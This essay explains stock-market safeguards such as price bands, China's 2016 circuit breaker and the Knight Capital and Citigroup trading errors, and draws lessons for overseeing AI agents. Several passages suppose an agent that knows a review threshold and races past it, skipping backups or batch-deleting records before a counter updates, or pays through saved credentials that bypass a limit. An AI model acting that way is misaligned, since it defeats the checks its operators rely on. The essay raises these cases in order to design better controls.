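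The plan has some rules for technical problems. If the processor has not yet published a stock's bands, a venue may calculate them from the same reference price. If a technical fault stops the listing exchange from reopening a stock after a pause, the processor publishes bands three times as wide for the first 30 seconds. Neither rule helps when a band arrives on time but is wrong.

A venue could protect itself by comparing each new band with recent trades. If a stock trades at $100 and has a 5% band, a lower band of $1 is clearly a mistake, and the venue could reject it and keep using the last plausible band until someone has checked the data. But venues with different tests might reject different bands, and some would then trade the stock at prices that others were blocking. A common test would avoid this, so it belongs in the shared rule.

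### Do pauses calm prices?

The exchanges believe LULD has made prices less volatile. Their 2026 filing with the SEC cites data from the trial years and studies by the exchanges and SEC economists. The SEC accepted that evidence when it made the plan permanent. But the exchanges designed the rule they were judging, and because the finding covers the whole plan, we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from the pauses.

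The bands reduce measured volatility almost automatically. If no one can trade more than 5% away from the reference price, recorded prices will swing less, even if sellers are just as anxious as before. In the worked example, the lowest recorded price is $95. Without the band, some of the remaining shares would have sold at $94.50 or less. The band prevented those trades, but that does not show whether the five-minute pause brought in buyers.

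As with Stop Logic, a better test would use near misses, comparing stocks that left a limit state after 13 or 14 seconds with stocks that stayed for the full 15 and had to pause. Almost 100,000 limit states a year would provide enough cases to match stocks of similar size that had fallen by similar amounts.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for price bands than for trading pauses. A correctly set band stops a mistaken trade regardless of what other traders do, but a pause helps only if buyers use the time to return, and too few seem to have done so on 24 August 2015.

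### Bands without pauses at night

When the exchanges planned to open overnight, they kept LULD's price bands but not its automatic pauses. The SEC approved the bands for 9 pm to 4 am New York time in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), and they are expected to start on 6 December 2026.

The overnight bands are also much wider, and they do not move. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 pm. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and its last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 pm is at $110, its bands for the night are $80 and $132.

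Price bands can fail to protect cheap stocks against a fall, because each band must be at least $3 from its starting price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1. If a stock closes at $2 and stays there, its lower band is minus $1, which the price can't reach.

A daytime pause gives traders time to reconsider and send new orders before the auction. The exchanges said they left out the overnight pause because they expect too few traders at night for an auction to produce a reliable price. The listing exchange can still halt a stock, but the halt lasts until the overnight session ends. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), the exchange's summary of a poll of its members, suggests pauses might still be useful for a handful of heavily traded stocks, because an auction could set a new reference price.

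The exchanges estimated that the first overnight bands would affect about one stock or fund a night, based on data from Blue Ocean, a private venue that already trades at night. Overnight trading still makes up only about 0.9% of US share volume, according to an SEC staff estimate cited in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). The exchanges plan to replace these bands in 2027 with ones that move during the night, once they have data from real trading.

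### What an AI agent has in place of a price

LULD can cover a whole market because prices are public. The two processors combine quotes and trades from every exchange into what the SIP Operating Committees' *SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative* (2026) calls "a single, easily consumable data feed". Every venue receives the price bands from that feed and must obey them.

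The actions of an AI agent have no common measure like price. Money is the closest, but it covers only payments and purchases.

Within one company, a shared spending limit could give some of the same protection. Suppose the company runs 50 agents and lets each spend up to $500 an hour. If they all make the same mistake, they can spend $25,000 in an hour without any of them breaking its own limit. The company could instead keep one running total for all 50 and have every payment tool check it before paying, so that a shared limit of $2,000 would cap the loss at that amount. This works only if no agent can pay by another route, such as a credit card number saved in a browser.

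If a company bases its AI agents' spending limit on their recent spending, as LULD bases its price bands on recent prices, it also needs a fixed maximum. Suppose the limit blocks spending more than 5% above the average of the last five minutes, and the agents increase their spending by 1% a minute. They stay below the limit because their own spending keeps raising it, and after five hours they are spending almost 20 times as much as at the start. In a market, other traders can see a slow fall in price and buy, but there may be nobody watching the agents' spending.

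The order of the steps in LULD is easier to copy. If an agent with a $500 limit tries to pay $9,000, the payment tool can refuse the payment but let the agent continue its other work, since it may only have misread an invoice. If the agent keeps trying, the software can stop it and call a member of staff. At night, when no one is on duty, the company can leave the agent stopped until people are back, as the exchanges plan to do with a halted stock.

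None of this reaches beyond the company. If a cloud provider blocks the agent, it has no common feed for warning the agent's bank or email service, and no rule requires them to block the agent too. US stock exchanges had a similar gap on 6 May 2010. The SEC already regulated all of the exchanges, so it could close the gap by requiring them to halt together. No single regulator has that authority over all the services an AI agent can use.

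## China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 1 January 2016 and suspended it a week later. It closed the market early on two of its four trading days. On both days, the last part of the fall was very fast and came just after a first halt, when traders could see how close they were to a second. The regulator concluded that the magnet effect had made the falls worse.

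China introduced the circuit breaker in response to the crash of 2015. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) reports that the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August that year. The Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) explained the new rule to its clients, who could trade Shanghai shares, in *New Circuit Breaker to Apply to Stock Connect's Northbound Trading* (2015). If the CSI 300 rose or fell by 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes and restarted with an auction. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the halt. If the index moved by 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

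### Two early closures

The times of the halts come from notices such as HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016).

| Date | Index down 5% | Trading resumes | Index down 7%, market closes | Trading between the halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 pm | 1:27 pm | 1:33 pm | 6 to 7 minutes |
| 7 January | 9:42 am | 9:57 am | 9:58 am | 1 to 2 minutes |

On 4 January, shares fell from the start after weak manufacturing data. Investors also expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. According to a UBS note published by the financial news site cnyes (2016), the index spent most of the morning about 4% down. After the first halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in only a few minutes. Trading in those minutes made up 11% of the day's turnover, at more than twice the average pace.

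Three days later the market opened 1.66% down, never traded higher, and had less than 15 minutes of trading all day. Tang (2016), a Shanghai newspaper reporter, quotes the exchange's figures showing that the index had fallen 5.38% when trading actually stopped for the first halt and 7.21% for the second. The index combined prices from two exchanges, so it took time to calculate, and the trading systems took more time to stop. Some trades went through as late as 9:43:02 and 9:59:09.

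On 5 January, a spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) said the first day's halts had helped investors to cool off, according to *Science and Technology Daily* (2016). Late on 7 January, the CSRC suspended the breaker, effective the next day. The spokesman now said that some investors had traded early as the threshold approached, which pushed the index into it faster, Kankanews (2016) reported. He still denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

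Shanghai's main index rose 1.97% on 8 January, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016). That rise is weak evidence against the breaker, because the CSRC had also just limited how much large shareholders could sell on the exchange, which removed another worry for investors.

### Why a trader sells before the threshold

The magnet effect can occur without panic. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models traders who have to trade for reasons such as needing cash. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their orders over time to avoid moving the price. If a halt might stop them from finishing, they trade earlier and in larger amounts than they would like, which moves the price more and makes the halt more likely.

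Suppose a fund manager owns a share that closed at 100 yuan yesterday and moves in line with the index. It now trades at 93.50. She must raise cash today, and failing to do so will cost her 3 yuan a share. She thinks the price is equally likely to end the day at 95 or 93.

- Without a breaker, waiting brings her 94 yuan on average, so she waits.
- With a breaker that closes the market at 93, the lower price leaves her unable to sell. If she sells at 93 the next morning, she has 90 after the penalty. Waiting is now worth (95 + 90) ÷ 2 = 92.50, so she sells at 93.50.

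Her sale pushes the price down a little. If the lower price raises the chance of closure to three in four, waiting is worth only 91.25 to the next manager in the same position. That manager has even more reason to sell, although neither of them thinks the company is worth less than it was an hour ago.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the effect can arise even in a market that otherwise works perfectly. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) describes two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, which is safe only while they can sell if the price falls. They can't sell once the market closes, so they must repay their loans before then. The only buyers are the pessimists, so their opinion sets the price, however little money they have. The optimists expect this and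 start selling well before the price reaches the threshold, which brings the closure nearer.

In this model, a breaker makes very large daily price swings rarer but medium-sized ones more common. Price records from before the breaker existed contain no magnet effect, so they can mislead the regulator designing it into thinking a given threshold is safer than it will be.

### A second threshold close to the first

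A 15-minute halt does most sellers little harm, but closure for the day leaves them holding their shares overnight. This may be why the index stayed near 4% down for most of the morning of 4 January without reaching the first threshold, and then fell to the second within minutes.

After the first halt, everyone also knew that closure was near, and sellers had 15 minutes to prepare. Sell orders piled up quickly at Shenwan Hongyuan, a large Chinese broker, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Because the index had overshot the first threshold on 7 January, it was only 1.62 percentage points from closure. CSI 300 futures had fallen by almost that much, 1.46%, in the worst single minute that Jian and his co-authors recorded that week. Their data exclude everything after the first halt on each day.

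Buyers also had reason to stay away. Chinese investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them, so anyone who bought after a 5% fall had to hold the shares overnight and could not make a quick profit from a rebound.

The US had already tried a pair of thresholds very close to China's. On 27 October 1997, its breaker stopped trading for 30 minutes when the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.5%. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 550 points, or 7.1%, and the breaker closed the market. SEC staff found mixed evidence of a magnet effect before the first halt, but thought that fear of an early close may have sped up the fall to the second (*Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997*, 1998). The US replaced these thresholds in April 1998.

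In March 2020, the US circuit breaker halted trading on four days when the S&P 500 fell 7%. The index did not fall far enough to trigger the second halt at 13% or the closure at 20%. If the US had used China's two-point gap between halt and closure, the market would have closed at a 9% fall. That would have ended trading early on at least two of those days, when the index finished down 9.5% and 12%.

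### The evidence for a magnet

The most detailed test of the Chinese breaker gives only partial support for a magnet effect. Jian and his co-authors compared sudden price jumps in index futures over the last ten trading days of 2015 with those in the four days the breaker was in force. In CSI 300 futures, they found jumps in 0.48% of minutes before the breaker and 1.60% of minutes with it, and the later jumps were more than twice as large. Jumps became more likely as the index approached the 5% threshold. Demand to trade also rose, but the supply of waiting orders did not. However, the chance of a further fall and the ordinary level of volatility stayed about the same, which is not what a simple magnet effect would produce.

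The higher rate is based on only ten jumps. The study also assumes that no major economic news arrived in those four days, which is hard to accept. According to *A-Shares Trip the Circuit Breaker Again* (Li, 2016), a Chinese newspaper report, the yuan weakened sharply on 7 January, Brent crude had fallen below $35 a barrel and US shares had dropped by more than 1% overnight. The researchers also excluded trading after the first halt, so they did not test the rush from a 5% fall to a 7% fall, which looked most like a magnet effect.

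Results from other markets conflict. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese* (2015) cites one study that found a magnet effect in Korean shares and another that found prices tended to reverse in US Treasury bond futures. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that China's daily limits on individual stocks calmed trading. But traders can still trade at a price limit, whereas a market-wide halt stops all trading, so these results may not apply to the 2016 breaker.

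Chen and his co-authors examined US E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached the breaker, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The researchers' model predicts this pattern, but falling markets usually become more volatile anyway.

The exchanges' trade body, WFE, reached the opposite conclusion about March 2020, finding that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. Its members run the breakers, so it has an interest in the result. The episode is also a poor test of whether traders rush to sell before a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Most of the selling pressure had built up overnight,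 which left little time for a rush.

### Were China's thresholds simply too narrow?

A simpler explanation is that the 5% threshold was too low for such a volatile market. Bloomberg counted 20 days between the start of June and early September 2015 when the CSI 300 moved by at least 5%, and on half of them it moved by more than 7%. At that rate, the breaker would have stopped trading on more than one day in four, even without a magnet effect. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, told Vereckey that China should have set wider limits than the US because its market is more volatile.

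Narrow thresholds explain why the halts happened so soon, but not why turnover surged between the halts on 4 January. Fear of being locked in better explains the surge, and traders described that fear at the time. The two explanations fit together, because a narrow threshold keeps the market close to a halt and so gives the magnet effect more chances to occur. The MWCB Working Group, which exchanges and trading firms formed to review the 2020 halts, rejected a 5% trigger for the US because of earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

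China's experience is therefore good evidence against setting two tight thresholds close together. It is much weaker evidence that every circuit breaker pulls prices toward its threshold, because it comes from two bad days when there was also plenty of negative news, and the effect of the rule cannot be separated from the effect of the news.

### When an AI agent would hurry

Automation alone does not produce a magnet effect. After the 1997 halts, SEC staff interviewed firms that traded with quantitative models. The firms said their models took no account of the circuit breaker and that nearing a halt had not made them sell more or faster. They were describing their own conduct to a regulator, but the claim is plausible because a program with no information about a halt can't sell early to avoid it.

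A language model may learn the limit from its instructions, an error message or the records of an earlier run, without being programmed with it. Suppose an agent has to delete 800 outdated customer records by 6 pm, and a check stops it for review after 500 deletions in an hour. If the agent knows the limit and treats an unfinished job as a failure, it has a reason to finish before the check stops it. It could skip its usual backups to save time, or delete all 800 records with one command if the counter updates only once a minute. The Shanghai exchange had a similar delay, and trades still went through after the index had crossed the threshold.

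This is an inference from how traders behave, and none of these market studies tested it on AI agents. It holds only if the agent knows roughly where the limit is, loses something by stopping, and can act earlier than it otherwise would. An operator can reduce what the agent loses by stopping. If the software saves the agent's work and the agent can expect to continue after a prompt review, it gains little by rushing. An agent that expects a stop to end its task has a reason to rush, like a trader who expects the market to close for the day.

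### Secret and random thresholds

Another option is to hide the threshold. Traders who don't know where a halt will come can't rush to sell just before it. Google DeepMind similarly advises keeping the details of monitoring from AI agents. But a fixed threshold becomes public the first time the market reaches it, so the exchange would have to keep changing it.

Suppose an exchange picks a new threshold at random each morning, anywhere between 5% and 9%. When the index is down 5%, a further half-point fall has a one in eight chance of triggering a halt. If the index is down 8% and trading hasn't halted, the chance is one in two. The pressure to sell still grows as the market falls, but it is no longer concentrated at a single threshold.

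The exchange could give every half-point fall beyond 5% the same one-in-eight chance of triggering a halt, so that waiting never suddenly became more dangerous. But a halt would no longer be certain at any level, and a fall that went from 5% to 10% would have a 26% chance of not triggering one.

Uncertainty about the threshold also deters buyers. Someone who might buy at 6% down can't tell whether the market will close a minute later, and brokers can't plan for the cash their clients will need. After the flash crash, uncertainty about which trades would stand had a similar effect. Anyone who learned the secret threshold could also profit from it.

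Changing what triggers a halt may work better than keeping the trigger secret. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, predicts that a halt based on volatility would produce a weaker magnet effect than a halt at a fixed price. Chen also recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, such as disorderly trading, instead of relying on price alone.

The operator of an AI agent can keep a threshold secret more easily than an exchange can, because the operator can tell its own staff and withhold the threshold only from the agent. But an agent that hasn't been told it may delete only 500 records can't plan batches to fit that limit, and may have to stop halfway through one. The operator can avoid some of this damage by telling the agent that it may be stopped without warning and requiring it to save its work after every few deletions.

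## Knight Capital, Citigroup and the kill switch

Trading halts and price bands apply to everyone who trades a stock. When one firm's program goes wrong, regulators want a check that stops that firm and lets everyone else keep trading. Knight Capital and Citigroup both had such checks, but they did not prevent large trading errors. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion, and sold $1.4 billion before canceling the rest.

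### A reused flag and a missed server

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest description of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fault was in a program called SMARS, which sent each incoming "parent" order to exchanges as one or more smaller "child" orders.

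The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders without end if anything had activated it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new program on servers with the new code, but activated Power Peg on servers with the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check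 the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first signs came an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them as they arrived, and no one acted on them.

Trading began at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but 212 orders went to the eighth. Suppose one of them was an order to buy 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time. A working counter would have stopped the router after ten purchases, but it had none and kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but had no way to pass that information to the router. The 212 orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000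 trades per order.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Reverting to the previous version is a common response to a faulty update, but here the previous version contained the fault. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those seven servers too.

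When the orders stopped, Knight had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74 stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all volume and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

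### Limits with no connection to the orders

Knight had several limits in place that morning. It checked orders before they reached the router, but the 212 parent orders were genuine, so there was nothing to catch at that stage. No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight also capped order prices at 9.5% away from the best market price, but the cap did not cover opening-auction orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

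The unexplained shares collected in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales came to $6.65 billion combined, growing by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders, so passing it did not stop the trading.

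Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. Their screen showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

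One of Knight's trading groups had a control that automatically shut down some strategies when their losses passed a limit. Knight therefore knew how to build such a control but had not put one on the router.

### The rule was already in force

The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule, numbered 15c3-5, in November 2010, and published it in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule covers any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for itself or for customers. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that do the following before an order reaches the market:

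- Reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Reject orders that appear to be errors because their price or size is out of range, or because they look like duplicates. The broker must apply the price and size limits to single orders or to all orders over a short period.

Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit limit of $10 million. The customer has bought $7 million of shares and has another $2 million of orders waiting at an exchange. If the customer now sends an order for $1.5 million, the broker's software must count the waiting orders and refuse the new one, because the total could reach $10.5 million. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups but didn't count waiting orders toward them.

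The broker must also keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control". A fast-trading customer may use its own software and send orders under the broker's identification, but it can't raise its own limit. If a customer is itself a registered broker, the broker may let it run some of the regulatory checks by contract, but not the financial ones. Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

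Brokers had to comply with part of the rule from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. According to the SEC, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks kept trading with data from a weekend test. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

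The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight had not built the hard limits that the rule required, so its failure isn't evidence that such limits are ineffective. But the case does show that a list of controls is little proof that a firm can stop excess orders. A better review would have set up a copy of the router away from the market, made it send too many orders, and checked whether anything stopped them.

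### Three meanings of stopping

People who talk about a kill switch may have any of three operations in mind.

| Operation | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | Prevents the firm or program from sending more | Orders already waiting at exchanges, and completed trades |
| Cancel waiting orders | Removes orders that have not yet traded | Completed trades, and a program that may send new orders |
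| Unwind positions | Sells the unwanted shares and buys back those sold short | Any loss |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers the second in its rule on "kill functionality". A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one program's orders and leave the others alone.

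The EU markets regulator, ESMA, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use a mix of switches and procedures instead of one button connected to all its systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw the orders. A firm whose own systems have failed may not be able to carry out that decision, so exchanges need a kill function as well. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to do so.

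Canceling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have sent more a moment later. For new orders, RTS 6 separately requires firms to automatically block any whose price, value or volume is out of range, cap the number of messages they send, and have arrangements for shutting an algorithm down.

Even a perfect shutdown leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought and sold. If Knight had blocked every order five minutes after the opening, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the average pace. Unwinding them takes more trading, so the block has to stop orders that add to a position but let through orders that reduce it.

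Unwinding positions in a hurry also costs money. A firm that sells billions of dollars of shares in minutes pushes their prices down, and a stop-loss rule that sells automatically can do the same. Freezing an account avoids this because it adds no sales. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to arrange in advance how they will manage the remaining orders and positions.

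### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's error. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, describes the error step by step in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, looked further back, and its *Final Notice* (2024) covers four years of trouble with Citigroup's trading controls.

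The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for working out the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system, entering 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

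The trader checked the field that normally showed the basket's value. But the index price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader saw the expected digits and went ahead.

Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block canceled an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. At 8:56 am the system displayed 711 messages in one pop-up, 65 of them from hard blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all" without reading the whole list.

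One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Its message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the same missing data, said only that the system could not find the basket's value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the total of the orders that had passed the hard blocks, about $196 billion.

The FCA's rounded figures show what happened to the basket.

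| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Canceled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader canceled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the orders over the rest of the day. That choice gave people time to react, although nobody had intended it as a safeguard. At 9:07 the trader checked a risk screen, expecting a long position of about $1.1 billion, and saw a short one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. By then an index of European shares outside the UK had briefly fallen just over 4% below its previous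 close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the FCA and PRA together fined it more than £61 million.

The staff responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The staff who usually monitored for them were on leave. A member of the team covering for them received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not pass them on. Meanwhile, that team searched the news to find out why European shares were falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The second team e-mailed the covering team at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader canceled the basket, and followed up four hours later because nobody had replied.

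### A hard block and a warning

The same pop-up showed the trader both kinds of limit. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders whether or not anyone read the messages. The soft blocks stopped no orders, and Knight's 97 e-mails had no effect, because both depended on somebody reading the messages and acting on them.

But Citigroup had set its hard blocks badly. The main one allowed up to $2 billion for each stock in a basket. The trader had meant to sell an average of about $166,000 of each, so the limit was about 12,000 times the intended amount and too high to catch a small slip. A limit on each stock also does little to cap the total. With 349 stocks, a basket of up to $698 billion could have passed, which is more than the trader entered by mistake.

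A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since May 2013, but its London desk had none. Eleven days after the error, Citigroup gave the London desk a basket limit of $4 billion. It had already cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

Warnings are still useful because a hard limit has to allow large legitimate trades. The new $4 billion limit is 69 times the $58 million the trader wanted to sell. The same slip on a $500,000 sale would create a basket of about $3.8 billion, which the limit would allow. Catching it would require a lower limit, and if nobody could override that limit, it would also block some legitimate trades.

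But people read warnings only if they are rare and short. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a Citigroup trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In August of that year, the bank's internal auditors had reported that managers in part of its share-trading business did not monitor whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Mitchell and her co-authors expect the same approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents. A clearer layout would have helped, but perhaps not much, since the trader in the larger incident accepted the final box even though it showed a single figure, $196 billion.

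RTS 6 is stricter about exceptions. Before a firm submits an order that its controls have blocked, the European Commission requires risk management staff to verify it and a designated person to authorize it. The exception can cover only a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The trader who made the mistake therefore can't approve the override alone. Reviewing 711 messages this way would be far too slow, but a firm that sets its blocks sensibly should have few orders to review. ESMA issued further guidance on hard and soft blocks in February 2026, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

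Automatic blocks can also stop working without anyone noticing. Citigroup had a control that suspended orders in a stock after its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020 the bank raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and it did not review the threshold again until after the error on 2 May 2022. The control suspended only eight orders that day.

A worse case came in May 2021. The PRA reports that Citigroup had asked its engineers to turn off some checks in its order router because another system already did them. A software bug also turned off the check for duplicate orders. The router then sent about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and an outside exchange was the first to notice, at 2:27 pm. By the time Citigroup's staff got approval and stopped the orders, at 2:45, the router had generated 1,066,493. At that rate, about 650,000 came after the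 exchange noticed. The staff who monitored the router saw no alert, because the alerts came from the check that was off. An alarm is more reliable if it runs on a separate system from the check that blocks orders.

### What an operator of AI agents can copy

The first lesson is to put the limit outside the system it limits. Power Peg's only counter was part of the router's code, and Knight disabled it by rearranging that code. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt to e-mail no more than 200 customers has a similar weakness, because it works only if the agent follows it. If the e-mail service refuses the 201st message, the limit holds even when the agent has misread its instructions. The agent must also have no permission to change the service's limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to one size limit without the required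 approval, which they did not know they needed.

A company should also control the point where its agent's actions are checked. US brokers must control the financial limits themselves because they are responsible for the orders that customers send through them. A company that rents an agent from a software vendor is responsible to its own customers in much the same way. If it relies on the vendor's limits, an update could change them without the company knowing. It is safer to send the agent's actions through a gateway that the company runs, with limits that only its own staff can set. The company must also withhold any passwords that would let the agent bypass the gateway.

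Someone must also have the authority to stop the system before anyone knows the cause. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute its router ran. Suppose a needless ten-minute stop would have cost it $1 million in lost business, while ten more minutes of a real fault would have cost $100 million. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. An engineer who waits for a diagnosis demands far more certainty than that. A company running an AI agent can make the same comparison in advance, write down what should prompt a stop, and name the people on each shift who may order one. Who may order a shutdown of AI systems beyond a single company is a question for governments.

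Knight's attempted repair is a reason to stop a faulty system before trying to fix it. If its staff had disconnected the router before they changed the seven servers, that mistaken change would have caused no trading losses.

### Half-finished work is not a position

After a trading firm stops trading, it has a list of the shares it holds and owes, with a market price for each. It can estimate its loss within minutes and close each position with one opposite trade. Knight's next step was therefore clear, even though its loss was enormous.

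Stopping an AI agent partway through a task may leave a more complicated problem to fix. Suppose an agent is replacing the password of a database that 12 other programs use, and a check stops it after it has changed the password in the database and updated five of the programs. The other seven can no longer connect. The operator can block new actions by withdrawing the agent's access and cancel waiting ones by deleting its queued tasks, but neither step reconnects the seven programs. Restoring the old password would reconnect them but cut off the five that were updated. Someone has to find out which programs the agent had updated, and its log may not show whether the last update succeeded.

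The European rule suggests a partial answer, which is to plan for the stop before the work begins. In this example, the operator could keep both passwords valid until all 12 programs had switched, so a stop at any point would do no harm. Some work can't be set up to stop harmlessly. If an agent is sending 10,000 customers a notice with the wrong price and a check stops it after 4,000, the operator can send a correction but can't take back what those customers have already read.

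## Order throttles and limits on message traffic

A limit on the price or size of each order does little to stop a program that keeps repeating an ordinary order, as Knight's router did. Markets limit repetition in three ways. An exchange can cap the number of orders a member sends per second, a firm can shut off a program that has run too many times, and an exchange can penalize members whose orders rarely lead to trades. EU rules provide for all three.

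### A cap on orders per second

Exchanges have their own reason to limit traffic, because their computers can process only so many messages a second. A message is any instruction to enter, change or cancel an order. If one member's faulty program uses up the capacity, other members' cancellations may arrive late.

The EU regulation on exchanges (RTS 7) requires them to have enough capacity for twice the message traffic of the busiest second in the previous five years. They must also limit the orders each member may send per second, but the European Commission lets each exchange choose the limit. Each exchange must publish how its throttle works and what the exchange does when a member reaches the limit, though it may keep the limit itself private. Members must test how a new trading program works under the throttle before deploying it. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification,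 the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) describes a draft revision of RTS 7 that mainly adds provisions on circuit breakers.

An exchange can queue or reject orders that exceed the limit. Queued orders may trade later at a price the sender no longer wants, and a badly written program may resend rejected ones. Cancellations need separate treatment, because a throttle that blocks them prevents a firm from withdrawing its own faulty orders.

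Software often enforces a cap with a "token bucket". The bucket holds a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each message uses up one token, and the system refuses any message that arrives when the bucket is empty. The most messages that can pass in t seconds is

N = B + r × t

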